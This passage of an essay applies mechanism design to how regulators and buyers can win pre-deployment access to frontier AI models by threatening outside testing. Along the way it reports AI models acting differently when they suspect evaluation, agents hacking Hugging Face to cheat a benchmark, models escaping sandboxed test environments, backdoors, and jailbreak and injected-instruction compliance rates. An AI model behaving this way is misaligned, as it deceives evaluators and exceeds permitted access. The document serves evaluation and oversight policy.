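# How regulators and buyers can get pre-deployment access from AI developers by threatening to test without them

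## What does a developer know about its model that a regulator or buyer does not?

Companies that build large AI models test them before release and keep most of the results to themselves. *Pre-deployment access* is permission for an outsider to test a model, or to see the developer's own results, before release. Governments want this access because some models may help people build weapons or break into computer networks. Large customers want to find a product's faults before they depend on it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers grant access unevenly, usually through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

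A regulator or buyer that is refused access can still *bypass* the developer by running an *outside test*, which doesn't need the developer's cooperation, or by building or buying a model elsewhere. It can also threaten to do so. Mechanism design, the part of economics concerned with setting rules for people who know more than the rule-maker, can be used to work out when such a threat would succeed.

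Suppose a developer has finished training a model and plans to release it in six weeks. A regulator wants to know whether the model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen. The buyer, a bank, wants to use the model to edit its payment software and cares mostly about how often the edits would break something. Both have read the developer's announcements but haven't had access to the model.

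### What the developer has on file

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts the non-public information an evaluator might ask for into four groups: training data, deployment configurations, internal evaluations and safety mitigations.

Training data matters to the regulator because a model trained on a lot of virology text has probably learned some virology. The developer can work out what share of its data has both civilian and weapons uses, and roughly how much of that got through its filters. Charnock and colleagues found no sign that any leading company had given evaluators more than an outline of this information.

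The deployment configuration covers the model's standing instructions (its system prompt), the tools it can use, and the scaffolding, which is the surrounding software that lets it work through long tasks. The configuration should matter to the bank about as much as the model does, since changing the scaffolding alone can shift performance a good deal.

Regulators and buyers would probably both ask first for the internal evaluations, including the scores, the transcripts of staff trying to make the model misbehave, the thresholds at which a score would count as alarming, and the number of attempts behind each figure. There may be two sets of scores. One is for the model with its safeguards, which are training that makes it refuse harmful requests and filters that block dangerous questions and answers. The other is for the model after staff have removed those safeguards. A model could score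 close to zero on pathogen questions with the safeguards on and very well with them off. The regulator needs the second score because somebody may find a way round the safeguards after release (a "jailbreak"). Charnock and colleagues point out that developers who publish only the first can make a system look less dangerous than it will be once it is jailbroken.

The developer's file on safety mitigations lists their known weak points and the exact settings at which the filters trigger, which is also the information an attacker would most want. Brundage and colleagues add the company's internal records: incident reports, board minutes, decision logs, and records of computing power, which could reveal a large model that the company has trained but not disclosed. The internal records would also include release plans and any test result that would make the company delay a release.

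### What it could find out but has not

Even the developer may not know everything its model can do, because it has seen only the results of its own tests. *Capability elicitation*, the work of drawing out the most a model can do in a test, takes skill and time, so a low score may only reflect a weak attempt.

Even careful tests can mislead, because recent models sometimes distinguish a test from real use and behave better in the test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3 model that Apollo, a firm that tests models for deception, ran with OpenAI. When the researchers edited o3's written reasoning to remove speculation about being evaluated, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. A developer with only the unedited result would have reported 13.2% in good faith. In the reverse experiment, inserting such speculation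 lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

OpenAI's internal agents hacked into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Anthropic's models reached the open internet from test environments that should have had no connection to it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* says the developers intended neither.

A regulator that reads the developer's files learns what the developer believes about the model, which may be wrong. By testing the model itself, the regulator may learn something that neither side knew. A developer could sensibly agree to share its files but refuse testing, or the reverse.

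### The grades of access

The most limited access is the public interface, the same chat window or paid connection that everyone gets after release. The filters are on, usage limits restrict how many questions a tester can ask, and the public already has the model by the time the tester finds any danger. Many outside tests have to start with this access.

Query access before release lets testers start earlier, but they still see only their prompts and the model's answers. Evaluators call this black-box access. A dangerous answer is strong evidence that the model is dangerous, but a run of harmless answers is much weaker evidence that it is safe, because testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts.

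Test results depend heavily on which version of the model is tested. A "helpful-only" version, which was never trained to refuse, lets the tester tell a model that cannot help with a pathogen from one that refuses to. Developers already supply versions with reduced safeguards to US government testers, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

The reasoning text, which a model writes before its answer, helps with the same problem. It can show that a poor score was a refusal, or that the model had guessed it was being tested, though it does not show everything. Apollo Research cites figures from Anthropic, which examined the internal states of its Mythos Preview model and put unspoken awareness of being tested at 6.5%, compared with 0.8% that appeared in the written reasoning.

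A tester with grey-box access can retrain the model on their own examples (fine-tuning) and see the probability the model gave to each possible next word. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training had hidden, so it gives a better estimate of the worst case. The probabilities let the tester estimate how often a rare answer comes up without asking the same question hundreds of times.

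White-box access gives a tester the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training, and its activations, which are the internal states that arise as it runs. The tester can look for an internal signal that corresponds to "this is a test" and suppress it, as Anthropic has done with its own models. Some faults, such as backdoors (hidden triggers that switch the model's behaviour), are hard to find without white-box access. Charnock and colleagues think a tester with only query access would struggle to find a backdoor even with the whole training dataset. They wrote that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model.

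Their proposal bundles these kinds of access into three levels, each of which includes the one above it in the table.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 | Queries before release, helpful-only version, reasoning text, filters on or off | System prompt, outline of training topics, statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 working days | Minor updates, low-risk models |
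| AL2 | Fine-tuning, word probabilities, filter responses | How the developer ran its tests, settings for tools and sampling | At least 20 working days | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Activations, custom fine-tuning, full access to filters | Full test reports and transcripts, breakdown of training data | More than 20 working days | Step changes, or releases that hang on the result |

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice asks its signatories for "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues read this as AL1 at minimum, though they admit that others may read the Code differently. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported paper from the defence think tank RUSI, uses the same three names but moves the raw reasoning text and the system prompt up to AL2. A developer could therefore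 promise "AL1" and, under the RUSI definition, withhold the reasoning. In practice, evaluators have also had much less time than the time column lists. The outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week, which is too short to make much use of a thick file of documents.

Staff and internal records can show what no test of the model can, such as whether the company ran the evaluation it describes and whether a manager overruled the result. Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance. At the lowest, an auditor relies on a few weeks of queries and written statements. The auditor can catch glaring dangers but largely trusts the company and would miss deliberate concealment. With months of interviews, logs and repeated experiments, an auditor could detect cherry-picked results. To rule out serious deceit, an auditor would need continuous monitoring down to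 the computing hardware, which Brundage and colleagues consider infeasible today. They estimate that the lowest level would cost between $300,000 and $600,000 and the top two several million dollars a year, but call these figures very uncertain.

The case for placing evaluators inside the company has grown stronger. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could never have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it does this kind of work and has been moving to become an embedded evaluator, but the point about timing is hard to dispute. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised embedded evaluators access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI signed its first agreements with four assessors in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026)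 welcomed them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but judged that they fell short of the pledge.

### Why a developer might say no, and why it might say yes

Delay is the most ordinary reason to refuse access. Twenty working days is most of the six weeks that our developer has left. Its staff have to supervise the testers, and the model may change so much in the meantime that the testers will have evaluated the wrong version.

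Developers also have trade secrets to protect. An outsider who can see a model's word probabilities can work out parts of its design, and an evaluator who visits several companies may unintentionally carry know-how between them. In October 2026 Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the talks as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval over the full text. Another of Reuters' sources said that the information a company regards as its crucial property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge risk. This may be the more troublesome problem, because an outsider can't tell whether a cut protects a secret or hides a danger.

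Developers may also worry about how a government will respond to bad test results. Earlier in 2026 the Trump administration blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Whatever prompted that order, a developer that saw it happen will hesitate before giving any government an alarming test result. Liability gives a developer a reason to avoid an audit if it expects bad findings, but a reason to want one if it expects good findings. After an accident, the audit record can help a court assign blame or help clear a company that behaved responsibly.

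Outsiders also bring methods and specialists that the developer may lack, and they notice blind spots. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given British and American government testers several versions of their filters, with details of known weaknesses, so that the testers could look for vulnerabilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says external evaluators can help confirm that a company's internal tests measure what they should. Independent findings also help with sales, because the bank's risk officers will trust them more than a brochure. Insurers need similar evidence to tell careful developers from careless ones and set a price.

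Charnock and colleagues observe that companies often volunteer for assessments that no law requires, and infer that the benefits might outweigh the drawbacks. That inference is fair for the access companies have volunteered, but this access has been mostly shallow, so it is little evidence of whether they would gain from opening up the weights.

### Some vocabulary, with a used car

A man selling a car knows whether its gearbox is sound. That private knowledge is his *type*. A local dealer would inspect the car, then pay £5,000 if the gearbox is sound and £3,000 if it is faulty. The dealer's price is the seller's *outside option*, which is what he gets if he and a private buyer fail to agree.

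The private buyer cannot see the gearbox, but she believes that four in five cars like this are sound, and she would pay £3,000 for a faulty one. To be sure of a deal she has to offer £5,000, because the owner of a sound car would otherwise go to the dealer. The seller must do at least as well by accepting as by refusing, which is called the *participation constraint*. If the gearbox is faulty, he gets £2,000 more than anyone who knew about the fault would pay, and this extra is his *information rent*.

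She can try to reduce it by announcing rules, which together make up a *mechanism*. If he lets her mechanic drive the car, she will pay £5,000 or £3,000 depending on the verdict. If he refuses, she will pay a specialist to trace the car's repair history and base her offer on the result. Suppose that the trace always finds a bad gearbox if there is one, and that she learns nothing from the refusal itself. The trace then saves her £2,000 in one case out of five, or £400 on average. If it costs £150, she has a *credible threat*, one that she would want to carry out if he refused. If it costs £600, she is bluffing, and the seller can work that out. She could still make the threat credible through *commitment*, the ability to bind herself in advance to something she may later prefer not to do, for instance by signing a contract with the specialist that she cannot cancel.

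An AI developer's type is its private estimate of the chance that its model has a dangerous capability, simplified here to "low" or "high". *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) models regulation along these lines. The regulator in the paper sees only a limited sample of test results. It charges an entry fee and offers a menu of licences whose value depends on those results. It tries to set the terms so that providers who meet the standard expect to earn back more than the fee, while the rest expect to lose money and stay away. The basic version assumes that each provider is certain of its own type, but the o3 experiment gives some reason to doubt that assumption.

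Bypass changes what a developer can expect if it refuses access. Without bypass, the developer keeps what it knows secret and releases on schedule. If the regulator can test anyway, the developer faces a verdict from a cruder test that it does not control. If the bank can buy from a rival, the developer may also lose the sale. The worse the developer expects refusal to turn out, the less the regulator or bank has to offer in return for access.

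## What can outsiders find out without the developer's help?

A threat to test without the developer is persuasive only if the test could find something. Outsiders can download a model if its developer has published it, or query a released model through its public interface. Otherwise, they can extrapolate from other models or ask people who deal with the developer. The first two methods reveal the most, but outsiders can't use them before release.

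### Models anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone with enough chips can run these open-weight models on their own servers without asking permission, and gets the white-box access that developers of closed models rarely grant. Testers still can't see the training data or the developer's own test results. Outsiders can reach a closed model only through an interface that the developer controls.

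The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, has tested several Chinese open-weight models. These tests are the clearest cases of a government testing models without their developers' cooperation. The government renamed the unit CAISSI in 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its duties, which include making voluntary agreements with developers and evaluating adversaries' systems.

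In September 2025 CAISI published results for the models R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. In software engineering and hacking, the best US model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI also built agents, which are programs that let a model act on its own, and planted malicious instructions in the material the agents read. Agents running on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to obey those instructions as agents running on US frontier models. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

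The Commerce Secretary presented this as proof that American AI dominates, so a reader might want confirmation from someone with less at stake. CAISI's later evaluations at least found the same capability gap. The table lists the Chinese model's score first.

| Chinese model | Results published | US model compared | Hacking tasks | Software tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | September 2025 | GPT-5 | 40.0% / 73.5% (Cybench) | 54.8% / 63.0% (SWE-Bench Verified) |
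| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | GPT-5 | 40.0% / 73.5% (Cybench) | 56.2% / 63.0% (SWE-Bench Verified) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 32% / 71% (CTF-Archive, partly estimated) | 44% / 78% (PortBench) |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 39.3% / 70.5% (CTF-Archive) | 41.7% / 78.0% (PortBench) |

CAISI keeps its own test, PortBench, private so that no developer can train a model on the answers. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% on the public SWE-Bench Verified and GPT-5.5 scored 81%, a far smaller gap than on PortBench. V4 Pro looked about as capable as US models released two months earlier, going by DeepSeek's own figures, but CAISI (2026) put it eight months behind. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it can't have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

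CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers hacking, resistance to hijacking and safeguards, subjects on which Z.ai, the Beijing company that developed the model, had published no results. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, ran them on rented chips and checked its set-up by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but it never refused during ten tasks that involved building an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw.

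CAISI needed developers' cooperation to test the American models, because its capability scores for GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's models came from versions without the filters that the public versions have. An outsider without that cooperation could have tested GLM-5.2 just as well but would have had a worse baseline to compare it with.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did a similar study in July 2026, limited to hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could do to ones that require ten years' experience in security. It also tested them on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from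 four months earlier, and on the network it got about as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

Estimates of the gap depend a lot on the test. DeepSeek V4 Pro was two months behind by DeepSeek's account, five on AISI's short tasks and eight on CAISI's wider set. On the simulated network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and had not been among the best models at hacking when it was current. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has only a few such networks. A model that stalls on one may lack the hacking skill for the next step, or may be bad at following a long plan.

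Running these tests is cheap. At advertised prices, one attempt on the network cost AISI roughly $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with $85 for Anthropic's Opus models. The larger expense is probably paying the specialists who design the network.

Testers who have a model's weights can still fail to draw out its full capabilities. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to improve their performance. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's maths scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplies, even though the prompt only tells the model how to lay out its answer. If Z.ai had not shared the prompt, CAISI would have published the lower scores. CAISI also did not remove the refusals Z.ai had trained into the model, though anyone with the weights can, so it calls its safeguard results a lower bound on how easily people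 could misuse the model.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) adds that Chinese models may behave differently from American ones in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect, for example because they contain a backdoor.

### Released models behind an interface

Our developer does not publish its model's weights. Once the model is released, the regulator and the bank can buy access like anyone else and send it questions. This suits the bank quite well, because it would be using the public version. The bank can give the model some of its old payment software, ask for edits whose correct result it already knows, and count how many break something.

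The regulator has a harder time, because a tester who asks for an exploit with the filters on may learn mostly how good the filters are. Government testers have had versions without them. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), for example, compares Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with unfiltered US models. The testers used 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The most capable US models ran code of their own choosing, the most serious outcome, on 20 of the 41 on average, while Kimi K3 did so on none.

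AISI used the same kind of access for its September 2026 report on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, testing the model with its hacking classifiers switched off. An outsider who tried the same tasks on the released version would probably have run into refusals.

Tests of commercial versions can even change how models rank against each other. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* covers a November 2026 experiment by the Israeli firm A Security, which planted 14 vulnerabilities in each of several purpose-built web applications. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of them per run, more than any of five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. It cost $0.81 per confirmed finding, compared with $9.54 to $31.85 for the closed models. Refusals may have lowered the closed models' scores, and so may A Security's own agent software. The firm tested no Anthropic models. The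 ranking is useful for choosing a model to run inside that software, but a regulator could not infer from it that the Chinese models are better at hacking.

Testers can get more out of a public version by asking questions that also have innocent uses. DualChem, which Scale AI developed with CAISSI, is a set of 600 such questions about chemistry. Scale ran it on about 30 frontier models and found that they were right about half the time, with the best near 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The models usually answered even when they had identified a possible harmful use. Scale kept the questions private for the same reason that CAISI keeps PortBench private.

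Independent testers also take a legal risk. Terms of service commonly forbid bypassing a model's safeguards, which is a large part of safety testing. The developer can close the account of anyone it catches, and some testers worry about being sued under anti-hacking or copyright law. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and report faults responsibly. It also proposed protection against account suspensions, for example by letting universities vouch for researchers or by giving suspended researchers a proper appeal.

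Such promises would help researchers, but they are a weak basis for a threat because a developer could withdraw its promise if it disliked the results. Protection written into law would not depend on the developer's goodwill. Testers who download a model's weights avoid most of the problem because they have no account for the developer to close.

### Extrapolating from other models

Before release, the regulator can still make an informed guess about how capable the developer's model will be. AI capability has risen fairly steadily, so the regulator can extend the trend to the model's expected release date.

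CAISI draws its trend with a method from school testing, in which models are the students and benchmark tasks the exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, its odds are one to one. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead raises the odds to about fourteen to one, so it should succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI then fits a straight line through the scores of each country's best models, by release date.

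The trend line is least reliable when a model is unusual, which is when the regulator most needs it. AISI reported that two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen since it began testing. A regulator relying on the earlier trend would have underestimated both. Trends also differ between subjects. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 equal to a December 2025 model overall but to a February 2026 model at hacking, and our regulator could learn little about pathogens from either comparison.

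Training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, gives another estimate. It roughly equals the number of chips times the calculations each can do per second, times the length of the run in seconds, times the share of that capacity the run uses. Twenty thousand chips that can each do 10¹⁵ calculations a second, running for 90 days at 40% of capacity, would do about 6 × 10²⁵ calculations.

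Inferring capability from compute is the harder step. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the US has about 16 times as much training compute as China, which should give it a 13-month lead. The institute puts the actual lead at about 6.5 months because Chinese developers close roughly half the gap by distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. An outsider who knew only the compute would therefore have overestimated the lead by a factor of two. The lead may also be growing again. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts it at up to nine months and attributes the growth partly to export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

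Even a good forecast will be the same for two developers with the same chips and release date, whether their private estimate of the danger is "low" or "high". This matters for the threat because the regulator learns how worried to be about models of that size in general, but very little about whether this developer is telling the truth.

### People who deal with the developer

Cloud providers know how many chips a customer has rented and for how long, which would supply two of the numbers in the compute estimate. Heffernan mentions accusations that Moonshot trained partly on restricted US chips in third countries, which China's embassy called entirely unfounded. A data centre's rental records might show whether such accusations are true, but they would not show what the finished model can do. Firms that sell training data could say more about the model's abilities. The House Homeland Security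 Committee found that American companies help supply training data for Chinese models, and those companies presumably know what subjects the data covers.

Customers can describe how a model behaves in ordinary work, and a few may have access before release. But many have signed confidentiality agreements, and few will have tested whether the model can help someone make a pathogen. Users of open-weight models are hard even to find, because developers have no record of much of the use. Current and former staff know the most, but a regulator can't control when one of them will come forward, and it may be unable to verify their account without the underlying files.

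Outsiders often learn little from developers' own publications. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, examined 857 releases by nine large Chinese companies up to September 2026 and found safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%. Only nine of the 31 had results available by launch, according to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). SemiAnalysis warned that the companies may have run tests without publishing the results.

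### The timing problem

Our developer's model is six weeks from release, and until then the regulator can't download or query it. The problem is worse with a model that the developer uses only internally, because it may never be released. Outsiders may hear of such a model only when something goes wrong, as with the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

Testing takes time after release as well. NIST (2026) published the GLM-5.2 results 31 days after Z.ai released the model, and CAISI took 36 days for Kimi K2 Thinking. A Center for a New American Security report, translated in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026), proposes that the Commerce Department publish an assessment within 72 hours of a major release. The Kimi K3 assessment suggests that faster assessments may be less thorough. UK AISI and CAISI published it a week after release, before Moonshot had put out the weights, and could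 run only selected tests. They estimated the model's overall hacking ability from a single benchmark, with a wider margin of error than for the other models.

Politics can also delay the publication of results. In June 2026, Trump administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal. The order asks developers to voluntarily share certain models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get them, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. CAISI was publishing assessments of Chinese models again by mid-July, but a developer deciding how seriously to take a threat of public testing would have noticed the pause.

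Outsiders can test open-weight models most thoroughly, but a bad result comes too late to undo the release because copies are already on other people's machines. AISI describes this loss of control as permanent. The developer of a closed model can still respond to a late result by tightening the filters, banning users or withdrawing the model.

For a closed model like our developer's, the regulator can threaten to start testing on release day and publish its findings about a month later. If it can withhold approval, it can instead threaten to delay the release until it has tested the model. The bank is in an easier position because it can wait a month after release, test the public version on its own software and then decide whether to buy.

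## How can a threat to bypass the developer work when carrying it out would not pay?

The used-car buyer was bluffing if the trace cost £600. A regulator that thinks a model is probably harmless is also bluffing if an outside test would cost more than it is worth. Jullien, Pouyet and Sand-Zantman (2017) showed in *An offer you can't refuse* how such a threat can still succeed. The uninformed side makes an offer and, if the other side refuses, concludes that bypass would be worthwhile after all.

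### The chief executive and the specialist

In their example, a newly appointed chief executive doesn't know how likely her firm's infrastructure is to need repairs, but an outside specialist does. The specialist's type, θ, is the chance that she will need him.

She can wait until something breaks and negotiate a price then, when both know the facts. She can bypass him by training her own staff now, which makes sense only if repairs are likely. Or she can offer him a contract now. If he turns it down, she must choose between waiting and bypassing him, and she can't commit to either in advance.

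Jullien and colleagues assume that bypass doesn't pay at her initial odds. She would learn nothing from a refusal if the specialist knew no more than she did, so she would wait and pay the negotiated price.

To see what changes when he knows θ, suppose a repair is worth 100 to her when she needs one, they would settle on a price of 50, and the work costs him nothing. Training her own staff costs 30. She thinks θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so its average is 0.5. Waiting gives her 0.5 × 50 = 25 and bypass gives her 0.5 × 100 − 30 = 20, so she prefers to wait. Bypass is better for her only if 100θ − 30 is more than 50θ, which means θ is above 0.6.

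She now offers him a flat fee of 11, in return for which he will do the repair if she needs it.

1. A specialist with θ below 0.22 accepts gladly, because he would earn only 50θ on average by waiting, which is less than 11.
2. A refusal can therefore come only from a specialist with θ above 0.22. If all of those specialists refused, their average θ would be 0.61.
3. At 0.61, bypass gives her 31 and waiting gives her 30.5. She would train her own staff, and the specialist would earn nothing.
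4. A specialist with θ of 0.9 would like to refuse and wait, which would earn him 45 on average. But he can see that a refusal will lead her to bypass him, so he takes the 11.

Every specialist accepts, and she never trains the staff. She pays 11 instead of an average of 25 by making a threat that she had no reason to carry out when she made the offer. Some sellers accept because they gain. Jullien and colleagues call this an "information trap", and they say the other sellers accept only because they fear that a rejection would reveal too much.

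A lower offer would fail. If she offered 2, only specialists with θ below 0.04 would accept willingly. The rest would have an average θ of 0.52, so bypassing them would still be worse than waiting, and they could safely refuse. Her offer has to be high enough to attract the specialists she is least likely to need, so that bypassing the rest looks worthwhile.

Making the threat credible with an early offer sometimes costs the buyer too much. If training cost 40 instead of 30, bypass would pay only at an average θ above 0.8. The buyer would have to offer more than 30 to reach that average, while waiting costs her only 25. Jullien and colleagues therefore claim only that the buyer sometimes gains from an early offer.

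Economists had already studied what people learn from a refusal. Balzer and Schneider (2022), in *Mechanism Design with Informational Punishment*, trace the subject to Cramton and Palfrey (1995), who asked which agreements everyone would ratify, given what a veto would reveal. Jullien and colleagues added a buyer who can use what a refusal reveals to make her own threat credible.

### The regulator and the developer

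The regulator from the first section can try the same thing. The numbers are again illustrative and in arbitrary units. Half of developers are low types, who put the chance that their model has a dangerous capability at 10%. The other half are high types, who put it at 70%. These estimates are right on average, but the regulator can't tell which type it is dealing with. Catching a dangerous capability before release is worth 50 to the regulator. An outside test costs it 25, and we assume for now that the test always finds the capability if the model has it.

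| | Low type (10%) | High type (70%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's payoff if left alone | 0 | 0 |
| Developer's payoff if tested from outside | −20 | −20 |
| Developer's payoff if it gives access | b − 2 | b − 15 |
| Worth of an outside test to the regulator, before the cost of 25 | 5 | 35 |

The inducement, b, is whatever the regulator offers in return for access, such as faster handling of paperwork. Giving access lowers the low type's payoff by 2, mostly because it takes staff time. It lowers the high type's payoff by 15 because the regulator will probably find a problem and ask for changes. An outside test, which the developer doesn't control, is worse for both types.

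Before making an offer, the regulator puts the chance of a dangerous capability at 40%, the average of 10% and 70%. The outside test is worth 0.4 × 50 = 20 to the regulator but costs 25, so both types of developer would ignore a threat to test.

Now the regulator offers b = 5. The low type gets 3 by accepting and at most 0 by refusing, so it accepts whatever it expects the regulator to do next. Only the high type could have a reason to refuse, so after a refusal the regulator would raise its estimate to 70%. The test would then be worth 0.7 × 50 = 35, which is 10 more than it costs. The high type therefore expects the regulator to run the test if it refuses. It would lose 20 by refusing and only 10 by accepting, so it accepts. The regulator gets access from both types without running the outside test.

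Any b above 2 would have the same effect, because it is enough to make the low type agree, and the high type then has to agree too. If b were below 2, both types would refuse and the regulator would still be at 40%.

Without the threat, a high type that refuses gets 0, so b would have to exceed 15. Because the regulator can't tell the types apart, it would have to pay both that much. The low type would then earn an information rent of 13 on access that costs it 2, and the threat removes nearly all of that rent.

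The developer would be better off not knowing its own type. It would then expect access to cost it 8.5, the average of 2 and 15. It could refuse any lower offer, because refusing would reveal nothing about its type and the regulator would still value the test at 20.

The refusal makes a difference only if the outside test costs between 20 and 35. Below 20, the regulator would test even if it had learned nothing. Above 35, it wouldn't test a developer it knew to be a high type.

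### Four conditions

The example depends on four conditions, and each can fail while the other three hold.

**An outside test exists and can finish in time.** The regulator values a discovery at 50 because it comes before release. A regulator that can't delay the release may get its results about a month after it. Suppose a discovery then is worth only 30. After a refusal, the test would be worth 0.7 × 30 = 21, less than its cost, so the high type could refuse safely. With the other numbers unchanged, the threat works only if a discovery is worth at least about 36. A late discovery about an open-weight model could easily be worth less than that.

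**The outside test would hurt the developer.** If the harm were 10 instead of 20, the high type would compare b − 15 with −10 and accept only if b were above 5. If the test did no harm, b would have to exceed 15, as it would without a threat. A developer might expect no harm if it thought the regulator's testers would mostly run into filters and refusals. The harm to the low type hardly matters, because the low type accepts for its own reasons.

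**The offer attracts developers with little to hide.** Faster paperwork is probably worth about the same to both types, but legal protection for anything the testers uncover is worth much more to a developer that expects them to uncover something. Suppose this protection is worth 18 to the high type and 1 to the low type. The high type gains 3 by giving access and accepts, while the low type would lose 1 and refuses. The regulator would infer from a refusal that the model is probably safe, and it wouldn't test. It would still get access to the more worrying models, but only by offering more than the full 15 that the high type loses by giving access, which is what it would have to offer without a threat.

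Lawsuits often have this problem. A defendant who knows he is in the wrong is keener to settle than one who expects to win. The plaintiff therefore learns from a refusal that her case may be weak, which makes her threat to go to court less credible. Nalebuff (1987), in *Credible Pretrial Negotiation*, found that a plaintiff can undermine her own threat by demanding too little. Presumably almost everyone with a poor defence accepts a small demand, so only defendants with good ones refuse. She has to demand more so that a refusal is weaker evidence against her case. The regulator has to be more generous for a similar reason, since both need refusals to come from people against whom the threat is worth carrying out.

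**The regulator would act on a refusal.** It has to infer from the refusal that a dangerous capability is likely enough to justify spending the 25 on a test. In the example, the test is worth running once the regulator thinks a dangerous capability is at least 50% likely, which requires being at least two-thirds sure that the refusal came from a high type. A developer that expects the regulator to attribute a refusal to trade secrets or a busy schedule risks little by refusing.

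People in laboratory experiments are not very good at this kind of inference. In Chang, Kim and Lim's *Positive and Negative Selection in Bargaining* (2026), sellers made a series of price offers to buyers who privately knew what the good was worth to them. In some games, the buyers could leave for an outside option. In theory, the buyers who value the good least leave at once, so the seller should conclude that anyone who stays and rejects the price values the good highly, and should hold the price firm.

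Buyers with low values did leave at once. But the sellers seemed unsure that these buyers had left, and after a rejection they cut their prices by much more than the theory allows. Over 15% of buyers stayed and rejected the price, which was sensible because the price was about to fall so far. Sellers earned less when buyers had an outside option, although theory predicts that they would earn more.

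The sellers did better with a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Their average price was close to what theory recommends, and most buyers accepted whenever it was profitable. This gives a regulator some reason to make one offer and not improve it after a refusal. The evidence is indirect, since the sellers could not threaten a bypass and the participants were not officials with specialist advice.

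Even a regulator that draws the right conclusion may not be free to act on it, as the pause on CAISI's reports suggests. Success can also weaken the threat. If every developer grants access, the regulator never runs the outside test, and the finance ministry may ask why it employs people to run one. If those people are let go, the next developer can refuse access because the regulator can no longer run the test.

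### If the regulator can bind itself

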